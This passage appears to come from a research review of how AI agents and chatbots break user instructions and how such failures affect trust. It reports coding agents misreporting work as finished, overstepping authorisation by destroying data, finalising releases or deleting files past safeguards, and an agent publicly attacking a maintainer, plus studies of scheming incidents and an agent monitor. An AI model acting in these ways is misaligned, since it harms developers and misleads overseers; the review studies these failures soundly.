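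*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 of these conversations, or sessions, from 1,639 code repositories. Of these, 14,789 came from developers who had saved their chat histories with a tool called SpecStory and put the files online. The other 5,785 came from an early release of the collection described in *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026). The sessions date from September 2024 to April 2026. About 60% of them took place in a code editor, where developers tend to follow the agent's work closely. The rest took place on the command line, where developers tend to delegate larger tasks.

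The researchers looked for episodes in which the agent departed from what the developer had asked for or meant, and the developer objected. A language model, GPT-5.4, read each session as a whole, because a complaint in the eighth turn may concern an instruction from the third. It had to support every episode with quotations.

This produced 29,896 candidates, many of them false. Sometimes GPT-5.4 had flagged something that never bothered the developer, and sometimes it had marked work as skipped by the agent when the log just didn't record it. A second pass with the same model removed such cases and left 16,118 episodes. Two experts checked 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine. They also rated how completely the method had covered 30 sessions, with an average score of 1.77 out of 2.

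GPT-5.4 then labelled what had gone wrong in each episode, and its labels matched those of experts 84% of the time in a test. An episode can have several labels, so the columns add up to more than 100%:

| What went wrong | All episodes | Code editor | Command line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violated an explicit constraint | 38.33% | 32.26% | 49.49% |
| Misread the developer's intent | 26.95% | 28.39% | 24.31% |
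| Misreported its own work | 22.58% | 20.36% | 26.66% |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.82% | 22.89% | 8.49% |
| Misdiagnosed the project | 11.56% | 12.78% | 9.30% |
| Did more than the developer asked | 10.20% | 11.50% | 7.80% |
| Ran a malformed command | 2.87% | 2.09% | 4.32% |

The first row is closest to prompt contradiction. One developer wanted a minimal database change, to allow empty values in a single column, and the agent expanded it into a full migration workflow. Other agents broke process instructions, such as a rule to mark tasks as done only after the developer approved them. The second row mostly contains vaguer requests. When a developer asked "could we paginate?", the agent built a page that kept loading more items as the user scrolled, which was a poor guess but didn't contradict the prompt. The developer then had to ask how to reach the next page.

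The categories in these two rows are not always clearly separate. Tang and colleagues illustrate a violated constraint with an agent that was meant to help set up passwordless login. The agent made a configuration change that destroyed existing users' data, then made further changes that would have deleted the user database again. According to the episode's description, the agent "should have inferred" this constraint once the data loss was visible. Some of the 38.33% may therefore involve constraints that the developer never stated.

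The 38.33% is also a share of complaints, not requests, so it doesn't mean that agents break 38% of their instructions. It probably overstates the share of all failures that are violated constraints. Tang and colleagues point out that developers may fix a small coding mistake in the editor without complaining, but tend to complain in writing when an agent violates a constraint.

The study provides less information about causes. GPT-5.4 attributed 73.68% of the constraint violations to an "instruction-following failure", which mostly restates the problem. It attributed another 4.91% to the agent's default behaviour overriding what the developer wanted, as when an agent added checks for unusual inputs to a script that was supposed to contain minimal code. It attributed only 4.30% of all episodes to lost context. A log often looks the same whether an agent has lost track of an instruction or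 disregarded it, so the low figure does not necessarily mean that forgetting is rare in practice. The model's labels for causes matched the experts' only 72% of the time.

### False reports

In 22.58% of episodes, the agent gave an inaccurate account of its work, usually by saying it was finished before it was. One developer asked an agent to verify that every part of a task was complete and working. The agent replied that all ten parts were in place. The developer then tried the feature and got an error because the database lacked a required column.

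In 27.56% of the misreporting episodes, the agent had also violated a constraint. Based on the study's figures, about one in six constraint violations came with an inaccurate report. The share was much higher in the HANDBOOK.md tests of office agents, where nearly every failed run ended with the agent claiming to have followed the handbook. One reason for the difference may be that the study counted an episode only if the developer complained, so it missed false reports that developers believed.

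### A falling rate and a growing share

From February 2025 to April 2026, the number of episodes per developer message fell. Over the same period, violated constraints and inaccurate reports each made up a growing share of the episodes. These trends are compatible, because other kinds of failure can decline faster. The invented figures below show two ways this could happen:

| | Earlier | Later, case A | Later, case B |
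|---|---|---|---|
| Developer messages | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Episodes | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Episodes with a violated constraint | 30 | 20 | 35 |
| Share of episodes | 30% | 40% | 70% |

The share grows in both cases, but developers encounter fewer violations in case A and more in case B. The number that matters to them is a product:

violations per message = episodes per message × share of episodes with a violation

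Violations become more frequent only if the share grows by a larger factor than the rate shrinks. Tang and colleagues report the two trends separately, and readers cannot tell from them whether agents now violate constraints more or less often.

Violated constraints make up a larger share of episodes on the command line than in code editors, but they occur less often per message. The command line has 0.051 episodes per message, compared with 0.132 in editors. Multiplying these rates by the share of episodes that involve violated constraints gives roughly 25 violations per 1,000 messages on the command line and 43 in editors. A command-line message may also set off much more work, which would make the difference per unit of work even larger.

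The low rate on the command line also makes the overall decline harder to interpret. Most command-line sessions are from the later months, so the combined rate would have fallen even if agents had not improved in either setting. The researchers report the falling rate only for both settings together. They did re-estimate the changes in shares for each setting, and the share of violated constraints rose significantly in both. The share of inaccurate reports rose significantly only in the combined data, so part of that increase may come from the move to the command line.

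### What "effort or trust" means

Tang and colleagues report that GPT-5.4 labelled 90.50% of episodes "effort/trust cost only", which means that something went wrong but the agent did no visible damage to the code, the project or any outside system. GPT-5.4 labelled another 8.44% as easily reversed damage and 0.07%, or 11 episodes, as damage that was hard to reverse.

Nobody measured the developers' trust. A developer who has to write "no, use the existing list" has spent some effort but may trust the agent as much as before, while another might stop using it for anything important. Both episodes would get the same label, so the 90.50% figure doesn't show whether broken instructions reduce trust, or by how much.

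The label is also unreliable. In a test on 100 episodes, GPT-5.4's severity labels matched the experts' only 64% of the time, and the two human annotators agreed with each other on 71%. If the model used "effort/trust cost only" as often in the test as in the full data, it gave roughly ten episodes some other label. The experts could then have used "effort/trust cost only" for at most about 74 episodes, the 64 where they agreed with the model plus those ten. The rest did not necessarily involve more damage, because the experts could also choose "no damage" or "unobservable".

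Only 11 episodes caused lasting damage, and in most of them an agent went beyond what the developer had authorised, for instance by finalising a release without confirmation or by rewriting a project's history and deleting unsaved work.

Tang and colleagues also report that the agent needed explicit pushback in 91.49% of the episodes where the log showed the problem being solved. They take this as a sign that safety depends on developers' attention. But they only counted problems that developers had complained about, so they were bound to find few cases where an agent noticed and fixed its own mistake before anyone objected. The log showed a solution in only 9.33% of all episodes, partly because people report failures more often than they confirm successes.

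### How often developers push back

The September 2026 release of SWE-chat contains almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 repositories. In sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and pushed back after it had finished in 45.7%, a total of 50.2%. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns.

Some of these interruptions clearly followed a broken instruction. One user asked the agent to update a project's README, a text file that introduces the project, but the agent started running installation commands. The user stopped it and repeated the request word for word.

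But Baumann and colleagues define pushback broadly, to include corrections, rejections, reports that something doesn't work, and users changing their own requirements. If the lamp's copywriter received three sentences as requested and then decided that five would be better, that would count as pushback. A small language model, Qwen3.5-9B, assigned the labels. It distinguished pushback from other messages with 79% accuracy on 100 test prompts.

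Most pushback probably has causes other than a broken instruction. On the command line, Tang and colleagues found about one episode of any kind for every 20 developer messages, although most of their command-line sessions came from an earlier release of SWE-chat. They counted an episode only when there was evidence that the agent had departed from an instruction or intention, and they could count several complaints about the same problem as one episode.

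A session can succeed despite frequent pushback. A language model rated the success of each session from 0 to 100, and 87.5% of sessions scored at least 50. These results are probably too favourable, because a developer who abandons all of an agent's work may never save the session, which keeps it out of the collection. Baumann and colleagues calculate that if 20% of all sessions were lost this way and each deserved a score of zero, the average would fall from 73.2 to 58.6.

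### Sessions that users disliked

At Meta, developers can mark a coding agent's work with "Like" or "Dislike". In *Wink*, Nanda, Khan and colleagues (2026) read hundreds of disliked sessions to find out what had annoyed people, and sorted the problems into categories, including "Did Not Follow Instructions". In one example, a user told the agent to run a particular code-review tool in its thorough mode, but the agent started reading the code on its own instead.

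The team then used a language model to look for the same problems in ordinary sessions, whether or not anyone had disliked them. Over five weeks, it found them at these rates in a sample of 42,807 sessions:

| Problem | Share of sessions |
|---|---|
| Did not follow instructions | 15.95% |
| Repeatedly failed to use tools correctly | 14.02% |
| Made changes that nobody requested | 6.62% |
| Got stuck in a loop | 5.21% |
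| At least one of these | 29.2% |

Of these figures, the 15.95% comes closest to a rate of broken instructions in everyday work, because it doesn't depend on users complaining. Nanda and colleagues don't report the share of disliked sessions in which the agent broke an instruction, which is a different figure. The category behind the 15.95% is also broader than prompt contradiction, as it includes answers only loosely related to the request, missing details and excessive explanation. The team required its classifiers to have a precision of at least 80%, so up to a fifth of the flagged sessions may have been flagged by mistake.

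The rate also varied by model. Agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed to follow instructions in 18.69% of sessions, compared with 13.19% for Claude Opus 4.5. Developers may have given the two models different work, so the gap isn't necessarily due to the models.

### Dissatisfaction with chatbots

The first research on ordinary chat studied older models, and such research rarely separates broken instructions from other reasons for dissatisfaction. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Users’ Dissatisfaction with ChatGPT Responses*, asked 107 people to go through their own ChatGPT conversations and mark the responses that dissatisfied them. The participants marked 511 responses and chose the reasons from seven categories.

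Their most common reason was that ChatGPT had not understood what they wanted, but they rated inaccurate information as the most serious problem. The category for misunderstandings combined broken instructions with missed intentions and answers that did not suit the user's situation. A separate category covered unwelcome tone, length and format, so an answer longer than the user had asked for could belong to either. The study suggests that people often felt misunderstood in 2023, but we can't tell from it how often ChatGPT broke an explicit instruction.

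People often did nothing about a bad response. When they did try something, such as stating their request more precisely or pointing out the error, 72% of the problems remained unsolved.

In the later *WildFeedback* study, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for dissatisfaction in a much larger collection without asking the users. They had GPT-4 search 148,715 ChatGPT conversations from WildChat, which also supplied tasks for IFBench. It found signs of dissatisfaction in 13,582 conversations (9.1%) and signs of satisfaction in 5,447 (3.7%). The nine signs of dissatisfaction included ignored requests and complaints about style, but also factual errors and requests to revise the answer. A user who writes "revise it" may be unhappy that the response broke an instruction, or may just want a second draft. GPT-4 agreed only moderately with human annotators on dissatisfaction (kappa = 0.50).

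These searches assume that unhappy users show it in what they write next. Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Beyond Fluent Responses*, using English conversations from Kim and colleagues' data. The users had marked the bad responses themselves, so the researchers could check whether software could detect their dissatisfaction from their next message.

A user's message only weakly indicated whether the previous response had dissatisfied them. Of 824 messages, 17.8% followed a dissatisfying response. The researchers scored each method by how well it ranked these messages above the others. Random guessing has an expected score of 17.8%, and a perfect ranking scores 100%. From the message alone, GPT-5.1 scored about 26%, and the best of the smaller models trained for the task scored 33%. Adding the user's previous message helped some methods a lot, but none of them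 scored above 33%.

One user asked for an Instagram bio for an Apple Watch shop and then replied only "SHORTER". The user was dissatisfied, but the response did not contradict the prompt, which had set no length. Other users are dissatisfied but write nothing that reveals it. Counting complaints can therefore include failures that are not prompt contradictions and miss contradictions that users don't mention. The data come from only 107 conversations with older versions of ChatGPT, but there is no obvious reason why users of newer models would complain more reliably.

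*From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026), a study of conversations with ChatGPT, found that frustrated messages were among the strongest predictors that a user would not stay engaged. The finding concerns behaviour, not trust, and doesn't show that frustration caused users to leave. Most of the study's examples of frustrated messages, such as "ur wrong", are also about wrong answers, so it is unclear whether users react the same way when a chatbot gets the facts right but ignores an instruction.

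### Reports of chatbots ignoring instructions

In March 2026, The Guardian reported that AI chatbots were increasingly ignoring human instructions. The story was based on research by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, funded by the UK government's AI Security Institute (TechCentral.ie, *UK research reveals how AI chatbots are increasingly ignoring human instructions*, 2026). The study was about "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues goals its developers or users don't want.

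For this study, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, collected posts from the social network X between October 12, 2025 and March 12, 2026. Each post had to mention AI, contain a word related to scheming or a strong reaction such as shock, and include an image or a link to a chatbot conversation. They then narrowed the collection down in four steps:

1. The search found 3,391,950 posts.
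2. A cheap language model, with instructions to keep anything doubtful, removed all but 183,420.
3. Claude Opus 4.6 read the text and images of these and scored them from 0 to 9 for evidence of scheming or related behaviour, and 895 scored at least 5.
4. The researchers merged reports of the same event, leaving 698 incidents.

The result is a collection of stories that people chose to post, so it cannot show what share of instructions AI systems ignore. Most of the 698 incidents also scored low, with 516 scoring 5, 152 scoring 6, and only 30 scoring higher. A score of 5 meant that misbehaviour was a more plausible explanation than an ordinary error, but that the evidence was incomplete, the behaviour was minor, or the post's credibility was in some doubt. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026), an entry in its incident monitor, cites the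 roughly 700 cases as confirmation of actual harm, but these scores are too low to support that claim.

To check the scoring, two experts rated 52 posts. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with their consensus slightly better than they agreed with each other (weighted kappas of 0.77 and 0.70). However, the researchers chose this model because it did best of nine on the same 52 posts, so its agreement on new posts may be lower. The sample is also too small to detect a low rate of false alarms, which matters because only 0.5% of the screened posts end up in the results. If the model wrongly gave a score of 5 or more to one post in 500, about 370 of the 895 reports (41%) would be false.

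Incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase. Posts that passed the first screening increased only 1.7-fold, and posts expressing a negative reaction to AI increased 1.3-fold, so more talk about AI is unlikely to account for the whole rise in incidents. But Shaffer Shane and colleagues could not adjust the count for how much agents were used. If many more people were running agents by March, incidents could have risen even if each agent misbehaved no more often.

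The incidents overlap only partly with prompt contradictions. Under the scoring instructions, the model had to assume an ordinary error when in doubt, so it should have excluded a lamp summary with one sentence too many. In the highest-scoring incident, an AI agent offered a change to matplotlib, a popular programming library, and then published a blog post attacking the volunteer maintainer who rejected it. Its instructions had not called for the post, so this was closer to an agent doing far more than its owner asked than to a broken request. The collection does include agents that deleted files despite safeguards meant to stop them, but "ignoring instructions" describes only some of the 698 incidents.

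### Whether benchmark scores predict preferences

If users care about instructions, they will probably prefer models that score well on following them. *Vibe Checker* (2025) tested this for programming. It added instructions to existing programming problems, drawing on 30 types that a program can check. It then scored 31 models separately on whether their code worked and whether it followed the added instructions.

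A combined score for instruction following and correctness correlated with human preferences better than either score alone. On realistic programming tasks, instruction following distinguished the preferred models better than correctness did. Adding instructions also made models more likely to write code that didn't work, so a benchmark that tests only one of these abilities can miss a decline in the other.

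This is a correlation across models. The models people prefer also tend to follow instructions well, but they may have other advantages, such as clearer explanations. The correlation does not show that a developer rejected a particular piece of code because it broke an instruction.

An instruction-following score is not enough by itself, because a model can satisfy a verifier with a useless answer. In experiments by Yoon and colleagues, one such answer was the single word "config". The combined score in *Vibe Checker* is less vulnerable to this because the code also has to work.

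General quality ratings can have the opposite weakness of overlooking what a particular user wants. A copywriter who insists on three sentences, for example, may prefer a response that a general-purpose judge would rank second. Shi and colleagues summarised the preferences that users had expressed in their complaints, generated new responses to suit them, and had GPT-4 compare these with responses written without that guidance. GPT-4 often favoured the unguided responses until the researchers gave it the user's preferences as a checklist. Even with checklists, it agreed with human judges on 57% of comparisons, while the human judges agreed with one another on 63%.

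A more direct test would be to improve how well one model follows instructions and see whether its users behave differently. An experiment by Nanda and colleagues comes fairly close. They built a system that monitors a coding agent and sends the agent a hidden reminder when it seems to be ignoring instructions, looping or misusing tools. For 15 days, half of the traffic at Meta went through this system, and engineers had to intervene 4.2% less often per session when it was on.

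The assignment was random, so the reminders probably caused the reduction. But they also corrected loops and failed tool calls, so the experiment can't show how much of the reduction came from better instruction following. A language model judged that agents had recovered from 88% of departures from the user's instructions after a single reminder, but in a separate test, reminders reduced the overall rate of detected problems only from 18.61% to 15.14% of checks. Some agents would have recovered without a reminder, and others ran into new problems later.

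## How a broken instruction changes trust

Suppose the copywriter asks for exactly three sentences about the lamp and gets four. The extra sentence reduces trust only if the copywriter notices it, blames the model rather than the prompt, and comes to expect less of the model. A copywriter who acts on this lower expectation will check the next summary more carefully or write it without the model.

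No study seems to have followed users through this whole chain after a broken instruction. Researchers have tested the links separately, mostly with false answers or misheard speech, so their results usually apply to broken instructions only by inference.

### Noticing the failure

Users can't lose trust over a failure they don't notice. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested how much it matters whether people find out that an assistant was wrong. In the third of their four experiments, students answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic. About half of the students then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, which the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, the assistant always argued for the right answer with some students and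 always for the wrong answer with others. In the fifth, it argued with every student for the wrong answer to the question they had answered correctly with the most confidence.

The table shows how many students accepted the wrong answer in that last conversation:

| | Assistant had been right four times | Assistant had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Students saw the correct answer after each conversation | 67% | 21% |
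| Students did not see the correct answers | 38% | 48% |

Students who saw the correct answers relied much less on an assistant with a bad record than on one with a good record. Among the other students, the difference was not significant. Two earlier experiments gave similar results with questions that students were unsure about. When students saw the correct answers, the assistant persuaded 95% of them if it had been right before and 61% if it had been wrong. When they did not see the answers, it persuaded 90% and 89%.

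The students without feedback resisted some of the false claims. When the assistant disagreed with them in the first four conversations of the third experiment, it persuaded them 81% of the time if it was right and 48% if it was wrong. But rejecting a wrong answer did not make them warier of the assistant later. Jones and colleagues suggest this was because nothing confirmed that the students had been right to disagree.

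Users often get that confirmation when an AI breaks an instruction. The copywriter who set the limit can check it by counting to four, and anyone who asked for a birthday card can see that "Happy anniversary" is wrong. Users probably learn more quickly from such failures than from false statements, which they may never discover, but this is an inference because the experiments tested false answers rather than broken instructions.

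It also applies only to constraints the user can easily check. Few people count the words in a long article, and a finished report may not show whether an assistant opened every file. A customer using a shop's assistant can't see its system prompt, so they may not know when a reply violates it.

### Deciding whom to blame

A user who notices a mismatch may blame the prompt. Baughan, Mercurio and colleagues (2023) found this in *A Mixed-Methods Approach to Understanding User Trust after Voice Assistant Failures*, a study of assistants such as Alexa and Siri. When a request had several reasonable meanings and the assistant chose the wrong one, users tended to blame themselves. For example, someone watching a fight asked how old Johnny Walker was, meaning the fighter, and the assistant gave the year the whisky company was founded. Trust was higher after this kind of failure than after any of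 the other eleven kinds in the study.

*Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of chatbot apologies, sorted people's responses to three kinds of error, none of which was a broken instruction. Self-blame was fairly uncommon. People blamed the user's own input in 11.8% of responses to factual errors, 10.3% of responses to biased answers and 4.1% of responses to hallucinations.

People can also blame a system for their own mistakes. In *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (2025), a study of cybersecurity chatbots, one participant followed correct directions in the wrong application and then completely distrusted the chatbot. (Its advice about firewalls was in fact bad, but that was a separate problem.)

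Even users who rightly blame the system may not know what went wrong. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, students whose assistant had been wrong four times rated two explanations on a seven-point scale. On average, they gave 5.7 to the explanation that the assistant had made errors and 5.9 to the true one, that someone had instructed it to argue for wrong answers. The copywriter has a similar problem, since the fourth sentence might come from a model that can't count or from a system prompt that requires a safety warning.

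Users will probably blame themselves less when a model breaks an explicit constraint than when it misreads a vague request, because "exactly three sentences" has only one reasonable reading. The broken constraint should therefore reduce their trust more. This is also an inference, since none of these studies measured whom users blame when a model breaks an explicit instruction.

### Expecting less of the system

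People can easily count three sentences, so an AI's failure to write three when asked may do more damage to trust. Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006) had people search for targets with the help of an automated aid. People whose aid made mistakes on easy trials trusted it less and disagreed with it more on difficult trials than people whose aid failed only on difficult ones. The first group seem to have assumed that an aid that fails at easy tasks can't do hard ones.

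This assumption is less reliable for language models, because tasks that are hard for a model are often easy for a person. Models usually write fluent prose, but exact counts are among the constraints they break most often. A copywriter who concludes from a fourth sentence that the model will also get the tone wrong may be mistaken. But the experiment suggests that people will draw such conclusions, and that a small, obvious failure could reduce trust more than a serious error in a subject the user doesn't know.

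People may also judge software more harshly than they judge other people. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) used the term "algorithm aversion" for people's tendency to avoid an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. In their experiments, people chose whether to rely on forecasts from an algorithm or from a human. Those who had watched the algorithm at work were less willing to choose it, even when they had seen it do better than the human. The researchers attributed this to people losing confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake.

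The fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues partly supports this for language models. It compared GPT-5 with human advisors, and everyone who received advice saw the correct answers afterwards. These are the shares of people who accepted the advisor's answer in the last conversation:

| Advisor | Right all four times before | Right two times out of four before |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90% | 55% |
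| Another participant | 51% | 45% |

GPT-5 lost 35 points after a mixed record, while the human advisors lost an insignificant 6. This fits the idea that people judge a machine's mistakes more harshly. But people accepted an unreliable GPT-5's answer at least as often as an equally unreliable human's, so this isn't algorithm aversion in the full sense. GPT-5 had more trust to lose, since in the first conversation, before either advisor had a record, it persuaded 83% of those who disagreed with it, while the human advisors persuaded 50%.

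The researchers did not tell people whether their advisor was a human or an AI. Of those who talked to GPT-5, 94% guessed correctly, but those who talked to a human did no better than chance. The comparison therefore includes many people who judged a human advisor while thinking it was a machine.

In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025), people's trust in a conventional planning program rose from 5.68 to 6.27 during the study, while their trust in a language model planner stayed low (3.97 before, 3.85 after). The researchers conclude that correctness is a key factor in trust. But the two systems also differed in other ways, and a plan can be incorrect without ignoring the user's instructions.

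### Comparing kinds of failure

Some failures reduce trust more than others, and Baughan and colleagues provide the closest evidence on broken instructions. They collected 199 failures from 107 users of voice assistants and sorted them into twelve sources. They then asked 268 other people to imagine one failure from each source and to rate their confidence in the assistant from 0 to 100. The ratings covered ability, benevolence and integrity, the three reasons for trust that Mayer and colleagues proposed. These are the average ratings for ability and benevolence after seven of the twelve:

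| Failure | Example | Ability | Benevolence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous request | Gives the age of a whisky company instead of a fighter | 62.6 | 67.9 |
| Activates by mistake | Interrupts a conference call | 57.9 | 64.2 |
| Stops listening too early | Multiplies only the first three of four numbers | 48.7 | 58.1 |
| Gives false information | States the wrong closing time for a restaurant | 44.0 | 54.3 |
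| Misunderstands the request | Plays scary sounds instead of the theme from *Halloween* | 42.4 | 52.9 |
| Doesn't activate | Ignores a request to set a timer | 41.2 | 47.1 |
| Keeps listening too long | Takes so long that the user turns off the lights by hand | 38.5 | 47.0 |

A misunderstood request is the failure most like a prompt contradiction, because the assistant does something other than what the user asked. Ratings of the assistant's ability and benevolence after misunderstood requests did not differ significantly from those after false information. If the same is true of text-based systems, writing an anniversary message when the user asked for a birthday card could damage trust in a model's ability about as much as a factual error does.

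For integrity, by contrast, false information produced the lowest rating of all twelve failures, 53.6, and misunderstood requests did significantly less damage. But the survey measured integrity by asking whether the assistant would avoid harming its users. For Mayer and colleagues, integrity also includes whether actions match words, so we can infer little from this result about how users would rate the integrity of a model whose output falsely states that it followed an instruction.

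The assistant that dropped one of four numbers did only part of what the user asked, much like a model that breaks one constraint. Failures of this kind reduced users' confidence in the assistant's ability less than false information did. Perhaps users forgive a partial failure more easily, especially if the answer makes the missing part obvious, as this one did by repeating the three numbers the assistant had multiplied.

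The survey has limits. People only imagined the failures, and they gave no rating before the first one, so the results can rank the failures but can't show how far any of them lowered trust. Voice assistants also fail in ways that a text chatbot cannot, such as not hearing the user.

Zhang and Lee (2024) studied real failures in *Sorry, I Don't Understand …*, an experiment with 163 students who used Siri in 2018 and 2019. Each student made 15 requests, wrote down the answers and rated their trust in Siri. The researchers randomly assigned the students to make either practical requests, such as asking about the weather, or social ones, such as jokes. They did not control the errors. Almost all of these occurred among the 82 students with practical requests, who got wrong responses 109 times out of 1,196 (9.1%).

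Students who encountered more errors trusted Siri less. The correlation was −0.33 after adjusting for how much and how well they used Siri, so errors accounted for about 11% of the remaining variation in trust. The researchers divided the errors into three types:

| Type of error | Example | Number | Correlation with trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant but wrong answer | Miscalculates a 20% tip | 70 | −0.27 |
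| Irrelevant answer | Responds to "Are you a robot?" by asking which app to open | 16 | not significant |
| Failure to process the request | Asks the user to repeat the question | 23 | not significant |

Zhang and Lee conclude that relevant but wrong answers harm trust most. They suggest that users may blame themselves or background noise for the other two types of error, but they did not ask the students about this. A simpler explanation is that the other errors were too rare for the study to detect an effect. The 82 students received only 16 irrelevant answers, the type closest to a broken instruction, so the lack of a significant correlation does not show that people tolerate them.

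The timing and seriousness of a failure may matter too. Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) varied both in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*. Each of 364 people watched a simulated AI system classify 14 images, either as a military operator looking for security risks or as a moderator protecting children on social media. For most participants, the system wrongly flagged one harmless image as dangerous, while a comparison group saw no mistakes. The mistake was either serious or minor, and it came first, last or at a random point. Everyone then rated their trust from 1 to 5.

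Average trust was 3.03 in the groups assigned to serious mistakes and 3.27 in those assigned to minor ones. It was lowest, at 2.72, when a serious mistake came last, compared with 3.35 when a minor one did. The researchers measured effect sizes with partial eta squared, the share of variation in trust that a factor accounts for once the other factors are set aside:

ηₚ² = (F × df₁) / (F × df₁ + df₂)

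Here F is the test statistic and df₁ and df₂ are its degrees of freedom. The paper gives 0.04 each for severity, timing and their interaction. But its figures for severity (F = 4.28, with 1 and 348 degrees of freedom) give only 0.01, a small effect. The same calculation gives 0.06 for timing and 0.04 for the interaction. Without the groups that saw no mistakes, the interaction was no longer significant (p = 0.08).

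Freel and colleagues emphasise the difference between the military and social media settings, but their study doesn't establish that people judged the two systems differently, because the setting had no significant overall effect or interaction with the other factors. In the military setting, trust was 0.85 points lower after a serious final mistake than after no mistake. In the social media setting, the drop was 0.55 points and not significant. Results from earlier research on robots are mixed about timing. According to the paper, late failures hurt trust most in one experiment, while serious early failures did in another.

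This suggests that breaking an instruction by adding a fourth sentence to a product summary would reduce trust only a little, since it does no serious harm, while a breach that got a safety notice wrong might reduce it a lot. However, the experiment did not involve instructions to the system, and its participants could not correct the mistake, whereas a copywriter can delete the extra sentence.

A system can also fail to fulfill a request by refusing it. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people 18 questions with prepared answers from an AI system. Some answers were true, some were false, and depending on the group, none, two or four were refusals. On a five-point scale, people were about 0.75 points less satisfied with false answers than with true ones. Satisfaction with refusals was about 1.9 points below the average for true and false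 answers. People preferred false answers to refusals even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones.

That dissatisfaction did not carry over to people's ratings of the system as a whole. After all 18 questions, they rated it on 13 items, including whether it was trustworthy, believable and reliable. They gave similar overall ratings to systems that refused and systems that never did.

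A prompt contradiction still gives the user something to work with, so the copywriter would probably prefer a four-sentence summary to an apology. But Nahar and colleagues did not test answers that broke an instruction. Their participants also had not written the questions, so they may have minded bad answers less than people who needed the information.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies isolates instruction following. At least among computer-science preprints, no experiment seems to have varied how well an AI system follows instructions while keeping the accuracy of its answers fixed. The Meta experiment described in the previous section came fairly close, but its reminders also corrected other faults, and the team did not measure trust.

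A suitable experiment would be easy to design. Participants could request several product summaries. Two groups would get factually correct summaries, one always with the number of sentences they asked for and the other sometimes with one too many. Two more groups would get the same summaries with an occasional false battery life. The researchers would measure trust at the start and the end, then offer everyone a final summary that they could accept at once or take time to check against the data sheet.

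Comparing the first two groups would show whether a broken instruction lowers trust by itself, and by how much. The other two groups would show how that loss compares with the effect of a false statement. The final task would show whether people who received a fourth sentence also began to doubt the facts. The existing evidence isn't enough to settle any of these questions.

### Checking more or using the system less

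Lower trust matters in practice if it changes what people do. In interviews with 12 users of voice assistants, Baughan and colleagues found that people often stopped using the assistant for the task it had failed at but kept using it for others. One person whose assistant confused names in their contacts made the next few calls by hand before trying again. Another largely gave up dictating text messages after the assistant kept missing words. A third stopped using it to look for a particular sweater but kept using it for groceries.

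Most of these breaks were temporary, and people rebuilt their trust with simple tasks such as playing music. An exception was a user whose assistant had always failed to play songs in another language and who concluded that it could not understand anything they said in that language. Earlier studies had found that repeated failures led people to use only simple commands or, in some cases, to stop using their assistants.

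The survey results fit this pattern. After imagining the failures, people rated their trust in the assistant at an average of 3.29 out of 5 for playing a song, 2.34 for texting a colleague and 1.56 for transferring money. People with more confidence in the assistant's ability were more willing to trust it with all three tasks. But many people would hesitate to let a voice assistant transfer money even if it had never failed, so the failures did not necessarily cause the low rating.

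Not everyone reports losing trust after an error. Ryser and colleagues surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about false statements from ChatGPT and similar systems. Of those who used such systems, 49% said their trust had not changed, 20% said it had fallen slightly and 31% said it had fallen considerably. About 11% said they adjusted their trust to the situation. One person trusted the information completely if a mistake would not matter, but only "70-80%" if it had to be correct.

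These are people's own accounts of how their trust changed, and the survey itself affected some of them. It included an example of a hallucination, and at least two people said that seeing it made them trust such systems less. Their reaction supports the idea that people need to notice an error before it can affect their trust, but it also means that the 31% doesn't come entirely from everyday use.

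In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) analysed 489,283 chatbot answers, each paired with the user's next message, from real conversations between 2023 and 2025. In about three quarters of the pairs, the user was replying to a checkable claim or recommendation. Of these replies, 28.7% asked for support, as in "Are you sure?", or disputed the answer. The rest continued without visible objection.

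Biswas and Lin found that users often question answers, but their data don't show that failures cause this, because they did not record whether an answer was wrong or had broken an instruction. If one bad answer made users warier for the rest of a conversation, users who questioned one answer should be more likely to question the next. The data seemed to show this at first, but the pattern became much weaker once the researchers allowed for some conversations having more questioning throughout. They also could not see users who silently counted an answer's sentences or looked up a claim elsewhere, so the data may miss much of the checking that follows a failure.

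In other studies, people kept relying on systems they had seen fail. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, students still accepted the assistant's next answer 61% of the time after four wrong answers and four corrections. About 40% would have switched to that answer by chance, given how unsure they were. In *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do*, trust in the bad chatbot went up and down from task to task instead of falling steadily. The researchers suggest that participants either trusted it enough to excuse bad advice or judged each answer on its own.

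People can also lose trust in a system but keep relying on it. Baughan and colleagues cite an experiment in which people rated a faulty robot as less reliable and less trustworthy but were just as willing to do what it asked. Freel and colleagues cite another in which people kept using an automated engine monitor after a simulated catastrophic failure. In the second experiment by Jones and colleagues, students got no feedback and rated the assistant with the bad record as wrong more often than the accurate one, but they relied on both equally.

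People have sensible reasons to keep using a system that breaks instructions. Deleting an unwanted fourth sentence from a summary takes a few seconds, while writing the summary from scratch might take ten minutes. One participant in the survey by Ryser and colleagues used chatbots to shorten or rearrange text they had written themselves, and kept only the parts they liked. Someone who works this way needs little trust in the model, because they read every output before using it.

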